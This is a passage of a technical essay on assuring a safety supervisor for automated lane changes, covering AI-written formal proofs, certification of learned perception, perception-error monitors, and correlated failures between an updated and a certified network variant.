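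A proof can show that the supervisor calls for the emergency action whenever the rules exclude everything else, but not that the action will work. Whether braking works depends on the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed, and SupERLog's arithmetic cannot multiply one variable by another. Engineers could get around this with a table of speed bands like the one for ignition timings, cautiously basing each stopping distance on the highest speed in the band. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the row for speeds up to 20 metres per second would require a clear gap of 25 metres, and the row for speeds up to 30 would require just over 56 metres. Both gaps would need to be longer to include the distance the car covers before the brakes act.

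With such a table, the hammer could prove that the supervisor starts braking before the gap falls below the required distance. The assumed braking strength would still need to be tested on real roads, since a wet surface can halve it. The table also wouldn't account for a van following too closely.

### Does the supervisor still have to be so small?

The supervisor consists of a small set of rules partly because verifying ordinary software used to take experts years. AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical program in the project had 18,000 machine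 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines. By comparison, a lane-change problem has around 150 rules and facts.

Nobody has to read those lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that experts can verify separately. In this respect, an AI-written proof is easier to trust than an answer from the Datalog hammer, which comes without a proof that its translation was right.

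EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show that certain test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, which is a narrower claim than that the library is correct. The guarantee holds for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one type of processor running Linux. Almost every program should finish without these failures, and the project could generate the formal statements automatically from existing tests.

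Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to its published standard. kirancodes's *log who watches the watchers* describes a separate project in which ten AI agents wrote their own zlib program and proved it correct. Both projects started from an exact description of correct behaviour. For a lane change, people first have to decide what counts as safe, including how hard the lorry in front might brake and how quickly the driver behind will react.

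Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if customers believe this, but the lane-change rules support the point. The hammer can check a new property in under a minute, and the gap in the printed rules comes from the choice of which properties to check. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream but has little confidence in the label "formally verified", partly because people use it for very different things.

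Proofs that take little effort therefore weaken only one of the reasons for keeping the supervisor small. An assessor still has to read its rules and judge whether they describe safe driving, which is feasible for a few dozen rules but not for 18,000 machine instructions. The supervisor must also still make a decision several times per second.

AI-written proofs would probably help most with the code around the rules. Engineers can specify exactly how a program should convert a variant's output into facts, or when it should add an unsafe label because a report is missing. Claude wrote its library proofs in Rocq, a proof language that can also express the multiplication needed for an exact stopping distance. But Rocq, unlike the restricted form of SupERLog, has no procedure that always determines whether a property holds. If Claude fails to find a proof, the property may be false, or the proof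 may be too hard for Claude to find.

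## What can "certified" mean for learned perception?

The update scheme needs a variant that has already passed safety approval. It is easy to imagine an engine controller passing, because engineers write down the ignition timing for every engine speed and an assessor checks that the software produces it. The lane-change car, however, depends on learned perception, and nobody can write down what that software should report for every possible camera image. If the old version was approved on weak evidence, its veto over the new version has little value, because both are doubtful.

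### Why a pedestrian has no specification

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, use pedestrian recognition to explain the problem. A rule such as "upright, with two legs" leaves out wheelchair users and people bending to tie a shoe, and looser rules will let in statues and advertising figures. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, which is also how engineers teach them to a network. ISO 26262, however, assumes engineers have specified the safety requirements completely and can check each step of the design against them.

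Training images are a poor substitute for a specification because even ten million labelled images define the correct output only for those images. In contrast, the rule "ignite later if the incoming air is hotter than 80 °C" covers every temperature above 80 °C, including those that nobody has tested. Dangerous situations are rare on the road, so they are usually rare in the training data too, and traffic can change after the manufacturer collects the data.

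Tests also support claims only about the data they sample. If a detector finds every pedestrian in 3,000 test cases drawn at random from a large collection of images, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in that collection. But if the images were taken in summer, the result may not hold for people in winter coats. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) gives this change of clothing as an example of a threat to perception software.

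Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 still apply despite these difficulties, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. If a component has no specification but engineers can understand its inner workings, about half the methods still apply. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret its inner workings, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods. A perception network has both problems, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can still apply. The analysis predates the current edition of the standard, but Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion from workshops with Swedish car-industry experts. They concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks.

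Some of the remaining methods also lose their purpose. Standards usually require testers to measure how much of the source code their tests run, because untested code may hide unwanted behaviour. A network's code mostly repeats the same simple calculations for every image. Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that a single random image can therefore achieve high coverage and reveal almost nothing about the network.

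Thomas and Conrad describe a partial remedy, which is to divide the operating conditions into many small sets, such as "a person on a level crossing at dusk in fog". Engineers then write a requirement for each set and check that both the training data and the tests represent it. This gives an assessor something definite to inspect, but a condition that nobody listed still has no requirement or test.

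### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. Its companion, ISO 21448, last published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. A network's failure to detect an overturned lorry usually falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. According to UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the next edition will adapt the part on software to machine learning and will not appear before 2027. Until then, car makers can use ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a safety argument. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail deep neural networks,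 the main technology in perception. By February 2026, ISO had scheduled it for revision.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety of an autonomous system as a whole. Its checklists focus on cars, but it is intended for other autonomous systems too.

Aviation has no finished standard for learned components yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet answered the comments on this proposal and that a second proposal would apply the rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, the agency released draft guidance on systems that operate with little or no human intervention and took comments on it until August (EASA, 2026).

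Industry groups are writing ED-324, a separate standard for machine learning in aircraft. They first planned to publish it at the end of 2024. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

The European agency's framework (EASA, 2026) illustrates the evidence that regulators want. It expects a manufacturer to state the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the system works safely and reliably under those conditions, and justify its selection and labelling of the data. After deployment, someone has to watch for falling performance and for changes in the incoming data.

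An assessor used to conventional aircraft systems would also ask how often the component fails per hour of operation. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted way to determine this for machine learning. So "certified" can currently mean only that an assessor has accepted an argument about the learned component under stated conditions. The value of the certified variant's veto depends on that argument. A manufacturer could put at least three kinds of software in the certified role.

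### A learned model with its own assurance case

The most obvious choice is a perception network like the updated one, with an assurance case to support it. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, worked through such a case for a publicly available network that detects objects in camera images. They considered one hazard, a stopped car ahead, and multiplied three numbers:

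- The car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten images per second, that is 0.0022 stopped cars per image.
- In the permitted conditions, the network's rate of misses is 23%.
- Every miss leads to a crash.

The result is 0.00051 crashes per image, or about one crash every 2.2 kilometres. No assessor would accept that rate, but Salvi and colleagues presented the calculation as a demonstration of the method and left the acceptable limit to the user.

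Assuming that every miss leads to a crash is extremely pessimistic. In the system described, another program tracks each object from image to image and loses the stopped car only after nine misses in a row. The crash becomes unavoidable after five more. If the misses were independent, 14 in a row would happen about once in a billion encounters. But successive images show the same car in the same light, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. The true risk therefore lies between one in four encounters and one in a billion, and counting errors in single images cannot narrow that range.

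Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) obtained a more useful number by giving the network much less to do. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, they carried out a thought experiment about a freight train with no staff on board, running on open track where people can get onto the rails. Only the obstacle detector uses machine learning, and only it needs UL 4600 and ISO 21448. Conventional software uses fixed rules to decide when to slow down, and existing railway standards are enough to certify it.

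This detector has three modules, each with two channels. The train accepts a result only if all three modules agree, and otherwise falls back to a safe state. Peleska and colleagues calculated that such a detector could stay below one hazard in ten million hours even with cameras as its only sensors. They limited the claim to speeds of up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure rates for faster trains. They considered driverless high-speed passenger trains impossible to certify for now.

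The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which is doubtful for networks with similar training. It also relies on a new statistical test to estimate how often the network makes a dangerous error, so an assessor would first have to accept that test. Even so, the design is a good model for a supervisor, because it limits the learned part to one question with a safe default. The lane-change car is a harder case because its perception must supply the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, and stopping on a motorway is more dangerous than stopping on a railway line.

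Experts do not agree on how good an obstacle detector has to be, either. Thomas and Conrad report that another railway project, safe.trAIn, considers it appropriate for the system to fail in 1% of the cases where it is needed. A detector that just met this target would stay below one failure in ten million hours only if the train met an obstacle less than once in 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years of continuous running. Comparing detectors with human drivers doesn't settle the question. Thomas and Conrad cite research in which train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, so a detector could match a driver and still fail to prevent most collisions.

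### A simpler detector with a narrower task

A manufacturer could instead certify a small conventional program whose task engineers can specify. Aviation already does this. In one arrangement Fenn and colleagues describe, a simple monitor meets the strictest of aviation's five assurance levels, while the complex function it monitors meets a level two steps lower. The same arrangement can use a simple backup instead of a monitor.

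Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with people. The robot uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compares it with its braking distance. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle as a person or a pallet. A similar program in a car could check for laser reflections from anything solid in the lane ahead. An overturned lorry reflects laser light much as an upright one does, so this program might detect the lorry that the certified network misses.

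Such a detector can support a claim like "there is nothing solid in this lane for the next 40 metres". Engineers can test that claim with objects of known size and reflectivity at measured distances. The detector cannot tell a drifting plastic bag from a rock, read lane markings or recognise that a cyclist is about to turn. Heavy spray may look like an obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues warn that safety requirements written directly in terms of raw sensor data can be too cautious or impossible to use in operation. The experiments with simple backups offer some evidence of how serious this problem is.

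This detector also fits badly into the published lane-change rules, because it would give no output on many of the facts in an explication. Under the six printed rules, a certified variant does not block an action it has not assessed, so the updated variant would often determine the action alone. If the detector instead labelled an action unsafe whenever it could not confirm that the action was safe, the car would repeatedly take its emergency action. The detector works better as an additional veto than as the certified variant. It would then reject any action, from either variant, that would steer the car into something solid.

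### The previous release, kept frozen

The easiest choice is to keep the previous release in the car unchanged. It already does the same job as the update, produces the same kinds of output and has a record on the road. Because nobody retrains it, it cannot lose the ability to recognise something it recognised last year.

A frozen program can still become less reliable as traffic changes. Salay and Czarnecki list this drift among the unsolved problems of learned components. A network trained before electric scooters became common may not recognize them, and a new windscreen or camera model can alter every image it receives. An approval that was reasonable at release therefore needs an expiry date, or at least regular checks against recent recordings.

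The road record is hard to interpret. If a human driver supervised the car, some of the good record is due to the driver braking when the software missed something. A million kilometres without an accident also gives little information about how the software handles overturned lorries if the car met only two of them. The frozen release has at least one known fault, which the update is supposed to correct. Its approval rested on the same kind of assurance case as any other learned model's.

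For the scheme as proposed, the frozen release is still the most practical certified variant. Its veto mainly protects against updates that lose an ability the frozen release had. It offers no protection in situations the frozen release never handled well, where a separate laser check would probably add more safety than a longer assurance case for the frozen release.

### False facts in correct logical form

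Whichever software holds the certified role, the supervisor depends on its explication. Suppose the car is travelling at a speed of 20 and the next lorry in the left lane is 15 metres away, but a network reports 30. The supervisor receives a correctly formed fact, applies the rule for slowing down and moving left, and approves the suggestion because 30 is more than the required 19. The car then moves into a gap half as long as reported, even though every proof about the supervisor's rules is still valid.

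The variant's safety label offers no protection either, because it usually comes from the same description of the road as the distances. A variant that places the lorry at 30 metres will also label the move safe, so the label will match the distances.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should not treat uncertain neural predictions as facts. A perception component should also report how uncertain it is, how long its report remains valid and under which conditions it should be reliable. If it cannot tell, it should report "unknown".

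The lane-change rules could use some of this without much change. A variant could report that the lorry is between 15 and 45 metres away, and the supervisor could apply its check to the shorter distance. An explicit "unknown" would also let the supervisor distinguish an empty lane from one that the camera cannot see.

Both additions work only if the network estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Ferreira and colleagues point out that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a narrow range of distances may not contain the true distance. If the network misses the lorry altogether, it produces no distance estimate, and so no range.

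### What monitors add

Engineers can add a separate program, called a monitor, to detect signs of perception errors. An input monitor raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. This catches some problems, such as snow on the lens, but Ferreira and colleagues stress that how unusual an image looks is not a reliable sign of danger. A network may process a strange scene correctly and still miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street. They also note that a backup sensor does not solve the problem of unusual scenes, such as an overturned truck, for a learned detector.

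Other monitors use the network's confidence or internal signals. A plausibility monitor compares the output with something the network did not produce, such as a map or the laws of motion. For example, a lorry reported at 30 metres cannot be 80 metres away a fifth of a second later. A check on motion can catch sudden jumps like this, but not a lorry that the network consistently places 15 metres too far away, because its reported motion is still plausible.

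Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that predicts an object detector's errors from the conditions in which the camera took the image. It uses eight attributes: weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether the image is blurry or low in contrast. They ran the detector on 6,127 labelled driving images and recorded where it missed something. An algorithm then sorted the images into ten groups with similar conditions and learned a rule for each. People can read these rules, which is an advantage over a monitor that is itself a neural network.

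Two of the ten groups were unreliable. One consisted of dark images of city streets on clear nights, the other of certain overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues removed these conditions from the permitted ones, which left 87% of a separate set of 2,626 images. They then tested several monitors in the remaining conditions, including one that raised alarms at random. The table gives the results as percentages of images. In the last three columns, only a miss that could lead to a collision with a stopped car counts as an error.

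| Monitor | Misses caught | Misses not caught | False alarms | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms for hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes (simple statistical model) | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
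| Readable rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The readable rules caught the fewest misses of any monitor and none of the hazardous ones, which contradicts the study's summary that they increased safety more than the other monitors did. They also raised by far the fewest false alarms, but that is easy for a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. Salvi and colleagues argue that little was left to gain once they had excluded the unreliable conditions. That may explain part of the result, but the detector still missed something in about 40% of the images.

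The neural-network monitor caught most of the hazardous misses, but it also raised a false alarm on 77% of all images, so a car that braked at every alarm would hardly move. The reported decimals also overstate the precision of the comparison. A monitor doesn't affect how often the detector errs, so caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 40% to 47%. In addition, only about a dozen images contain hazardous misses.

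A manufacturer that adds a monitor to the update scheme also has to decide how the supervisor should respond to an alarm about the certified variant. If the supervisor ignores that variant's labels during an alarm, the updated variant acts without a veto just when perception is difficult. It is safer to treat every action as unsafe until the alarm ends, but then each false alarm triggers the emergency action.

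The updated variant needs its own monitor, because retraining can change where a network fails. Salvi and colleagues designed theirs so that engineers can continue training it whenever the detector changes. Just after an update, though, the monitor has had the least training on the updated variant, which is the one that most needs monitoring.

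## What if both variants make the same mistake?

If the certified and updated variants both miss an overturned lorry, both will report a clear lane, and no rule that compares their outputs can stop the car from hitting the lorry. Under the agreement rule, the system misses a hazard only when both variants miss it. The printed lane-change rules are weaker because they sometimes rely on one variant's output alone. But even the agreement rule adds little protection if the two variants tend to fail on the same inputs.

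### The joint failure rate

Let $x$ be one input, meaning everything the sensors deliver at one moment. Let $p_c(x)$ and $p_u(x)$ be the probabilities that the certified and updated variants, respectively, fail on $x$. Assume that, for a given input, a failure of one variant doesn't change the other's chance of failing. The probability that both fail on $x$ is then $p_c(x)\,p_u(x)$, and the joint failure rate is the average of this product over all the inputs the car meets.

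The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If $P_c$ and $P_u$ are the variants' overall failure rates, it follows that

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P_c P_u + \text{Cov}(p_c, p_u).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one variant tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if the difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

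If two variants each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together on 0.01% of inputs, or one in 10,000. But their failures might all fall in a hard tenth of the inputs, such as rainy nights, where each variant fails 10% of the time independently of the other. Each variant would still fail on 1% of all inputs, but they would fail together on 1% of the hard inputs. That is 0.1% of all inputs, ten times the rate when failures are independent across all inputs.

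A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so once both variants are trained, each $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The formula still holds because the inputs are random. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that, for software in general, a program that has failed on an input will fail on it again, but nobody can predict which inputs will come. The joint failure rate therefore depends on where and when people drive. If half of a car's driving were on rainy nights, the two variants in the example would fail together on 0.5% of inputs.

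Many studies report a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For two variants with the same small failure rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their failures, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, derive the approximation

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx p^2 + \rho p.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a correlation of only 0.09 produces the tenfold increase in the example. A correlation of 0.6 gives a joint failure rate of about 0.6%, so the second variant would catch only about four in ten of the first one's failures.

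### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned perception. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority result. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and N independent versions cost around N times as much as one. Supporters justified the expense by assuming that programs from separate teams would fail independently.

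Some systems used two versions of a program and required their results to agree. Swedish State Railways ran two programs in the signalling system for the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if their results differed.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with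 those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed, and the other four were right in more than 99%. Yet in some cases eight programs failed together. If they had failed independently at these rates, the chance of at least one such case in the million cases would have been less than one in ten billion.

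The experiment probably overstates the number of dangerous shared failures. It counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, even though only one of them, the launch decision, would have had an effect outside the computer. Most of the students who wrote the programs also had only a few months' work experience. Neither point explains why the failures coincided so often.

In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined the faults themselves. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), the sources of correlation this work identified include shared readings of ambiguous requirements and similar design strategies.

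### Why separate teams are not enough

A mathematical explanation was available before the experiment appeared. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, described how prone programmers are to make mistakes that cause failures on the same input. Imagine every program that competent teams might write for a specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that would fail on input $x$. Two teams working separately are then like two random draws from this collection. Because both draws have the same $\theta$, the covariance turns into a variance:

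$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar\theta^{\,2} + \text{Var}(\theta),$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of $\theta(x)$ over all inputs. A variance is never negative, so in this model separate teams cannot do better than independent failures. They match them only if every input is equally hard.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so the covariance can be negative. If one variant failed only in the dark and the other only in bright, low sun, the two would never fail together. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a system with several versions therefore need not be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently.

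A supervisor's two variants should be prone to mistakes in different situations. Having different people build them helps only if it produces this difference.

### Networks trained for the same task

N-version machine learning applies the same idea to trained models. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the agreement rule. Doran and Reif accepted a handwritten digit only if two networks recognised it as the same digit. In a test on 10,000 images, two networks that differed only in the numerical precision of their internal signals had error rates of 1.60% and 1.51%, and agreed on a wrong digit in 1.12% of images. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been 0.02% or less.

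Pairing the first of these networks with one of a different type worked better. The second network was convolutional, meaning it searches for small patterns across the image, and had an error rate of 0.42% on its own. The two agreed on a wrong digit in 0.19% of images, so the weaker network still caught more than half of the stronger one's errors.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three networks of different designs on the same photographs of German traffic signs. On their own, the networks recognised 94.17%, 97.37% and 98.13% of the test signs. A majority vote reached 97.88%, slightly less than the best network alone. If the networks' errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been wrong on only 0.31% of signs. The vote was wrong on 2.12%, about seven times as many.

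A vote that gave more weight to confident networks and to those with fewer dangerous errors reached 98.40%. Gao and colleagues also made small changes to the images to mislead the networks. Under one strong attack, the three networks' accuracy fell to between 47% and 57%, and the majority vote reached 62%. They describe the vote as much more robust than a single model, but they compare it with the weakest of the three. It was only five percentage points more accurate than the best one.

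*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) provides the most useful evidence about updates, because some of its pairs consist of an older and a newer release of the same detector. Nagao and Machida ran seven detectors on driving-simulator images and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n are successive releases in one family, while FCOS and SSD have different designs. The table's average error rates and figures for independent errors are calculated from the published results.

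| Pair of detectors | Average error rate of the two | Errors that both make | Highest value if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n | 20.3% | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 17.4% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

About three-quarters of the errors made by one YOLO release are also made by the other. For YOLOv8n and FCOS, the share is a little under half. Even FCOS and SSD, the best of the 21 pairs, share nearly twice as many errors as they would if their errors were independent.

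These detectors are far less accurate than any an assessor would approve, and the images come from one simulated town. Some of the shared errors probably involve objects too distant or well hidden for any detector, and these errors may not matter for safety. I still expect the gap between related and unrelated detectors to appear on real roads.

### Why an update adds little diversity

An updated variant usually has much in common with the certified one. Engineers tend to keep the old training images and add new ones, follow the same labelling guidelines and reuse most of the architecture. They often start training from the old network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

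Gottschalk and colleagues measured how training data, network design and the method of choosing random starting weights affect the correlation between two networks' errors. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple pictures of animals and machines. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for pictures. Adding a layer to one network or changing how its starting weights were chosen made almost no difference. Using separate training images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for pictures. The study didn't test pairs in which one network started from the other's trained weights, as updates often do. Such pairs would probably be more alike.

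The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. It was 0.99 or 1 in the eighth of the images with the greatest combined confidence, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 in the least confident eighth. Some of the confident shared errors may come from wrong labels in the test set, but the result is still a reason not to treat two confident, matching answers as strong evidence that the answer is correct.

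Variants trained on the same labels can learn the same mistakes, and tests can fail to reveal them. If the labelling guidelines don't mention overturned vehicles, the people who label the images may leave those vehicles unlabelled, and both variants will learn to ignore them. If the test images follow the same guidelines, the test will count a missed overturned lorry as a correct result.

Shared training data can also leave both variants unprepared for the same roads. In *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, De Candido (2023) trained lane-change prediction models on one public collection of motorway recordings and tested them on another, which reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Two variants trained on the same collection could both lose accuracy in this way when the car enters unfamiliar traffic.

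The certified variant can still be useful when the two variants' failures are highly correlated. Suppose it fails on 1% of inputs, and the update corrects the failures on 0.6% of inputs but introduces new ones on another 0.2%. The updated variant then fails on 0.6% of inputs, both variants fail on 0.4%, and the correlation is about 0.5. The certified variant is right on every input where the update introduced a failure, so the agreement rule blocks all of those mistakes. It does not block mistakes on the 0.4% where both fail. If the update had introduced no new failures, the certified variant would fail wherever the updated one did and would add no protection against missed hazards.

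### Ways to make the variants differ

Separate training data is the most direct remedy, but it reduced the correlation only moderately in the experiments with letters and pictures. It is also expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one road image costs between €0.78 and €22.50 at 2019 German wages, so a second set of a million images would cost roughly €0.8 million to €22.5 million.

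A manufacturer could avoid this cost by dividing its existing images between the variants, but each variant would then learn from fewer images. Doran and Reif split 60,000 digit images between two identical networks and added their outputs. Together, the networks recognised 99.57% of the test digits, while one network trained on all the images recognised 99.58%.

Adding a layer had almost no effect on the correlation between the variants' errors, but replacing a YOLO detector with FCOS roughly halved the shared errors. These results are compatible because an extra layer is a small change, and detectors from different developers may also differ in how they were trained. A manufacturer that wants fewer shared errors has to develop and maintain a second perception system, because updating the first one will not achieve this.

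Engineers can also train networks to avoid each other's mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues penalized one network for repeating the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty reduced the correlation for letters to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to roughly 72%, so networks can share fewer mistakes simply because each makes more of its own.

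Different sensors are more promising because a situation that is hard with one may be easier with another. In a toy experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same images of letters. All five were still wrong together on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

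Extra cameras of the same kind help less. Nagao and Machida placed five cameras across 1.2 metres of a simulated car and ran YOLOv8n on each image. All five views shared 9.7% of errors. With a single camera, YOLOv8n and a second detector, RT-DETR, shared 9.6%.

Neither experiment tests a camera against a laser or radar, which respond to different physical properties. A laser sensor supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less than a camera, while heavy spray may affect both. The lane-change assistant already uses different sensors for its variants, which should make them less likely to fail together. But using different sensors makes disagreements harder to interpret, and the manufacturer has to pay for the second sensor and keep the two aligned.

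Littlewood and Miller's theory most clearly supports using a different method, such as the conventional program that checks for laser reflections from anything solid in the lane. That program uses no training images or labels, so it has none in common with the networks. It can still fail in the same spray, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that the reliability of any particular combination is hard to determine.

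### Measuring the overlap

A manufacturer can check for shared mistakes with a comparison that Nogueira and colleagues used on AI-written programs. If one variant fails on $F_1$ of $T$ test scenes, the other fails on $F_2$, and their failures are independent, both should fail on about $F_1F_2/T$ of the same scenes. With 10,000 scenes and 100 failures each, that is one scene. If both fail on 60 of the same scenes, their mistakes are strongly related.

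In the study, twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than they would have if they failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when one AI model had written all three. The study did not include the strongest current models, and the stronger models it did include had more distinctive failures, so these percentages may already be out of date.

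Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Perception variants could likewise share a fault but fail in different scenes. One might miss an overturned lorry at dusk and the other at noon, both because they had learned to recognise lorries by their wheels touching the road. A tester with few such scenes could record these as unrelated failures.

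Proving that two variants rarely fail together is much harder than finding a mistake they share. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that a manufacturer would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that perception is safer than a human driver. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, because the manufacturer could test each one against a much less demanding target. If the subsystems' errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the number would rise to 37 billion. The correlations in the team's own experiments were much higher, and at those levels using two subsystems would reduce the number of images by a factor of ten at most.

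The manufacturer would also have to prove that the correlation is low enough, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving this takes about as many images as the direct test. An assurance case should therefore not multiply the variants' failure rates without strong evidence of independence. The two variants that failed together on 60 of 10,000 scenes have a measured joint failure rate of 0.6%, but multiplying their individual rates gives 0.01%.

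## What does requiring agreement cost, and when is a simple fallback better?

Two variants that make different mistakes can each catch hazards the other misses. They also raise different false alarms, and under the agreement rule a false alarm from either one blocks a safe action. A car that keeps blocking safe actions is of little use, and on a motorway it may be dangerous. The main alternative is the Simplex architecture, which keeps a simple controller in reserve instead of a second full-sized variant.

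### A false block every 50 seconds

Let $f_c$ and $f_u$ be the shares of safe actions that the certified and updated variants wrongly label unsafe. The agreement rule lets a safe action through only if neither variant blocks it, so

$$P(\text{false block}) = f_c + f_u - P(\text{both block}).$$

Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and each variant wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. One variant produces a false block every 1,000 decisions on average, or about every 100 seconds. Two variants with independent false blocks wrongly block just under 0.2% of decisions, or one about every 50 seconds. A false block triggers the emergency action if the car has no other acceptable action at that moment.

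The table below also includes missed hazards. It assumes that each variant misses 1% of hazards and that all mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Hazards missed | Average time between false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One variant decides alone | 1% | 100 seconds |
| Both variants must label the action safe (agreement rule) | 0.01% | 50 seconds |
| One safe label is enough | 1.99% | 28 hours |

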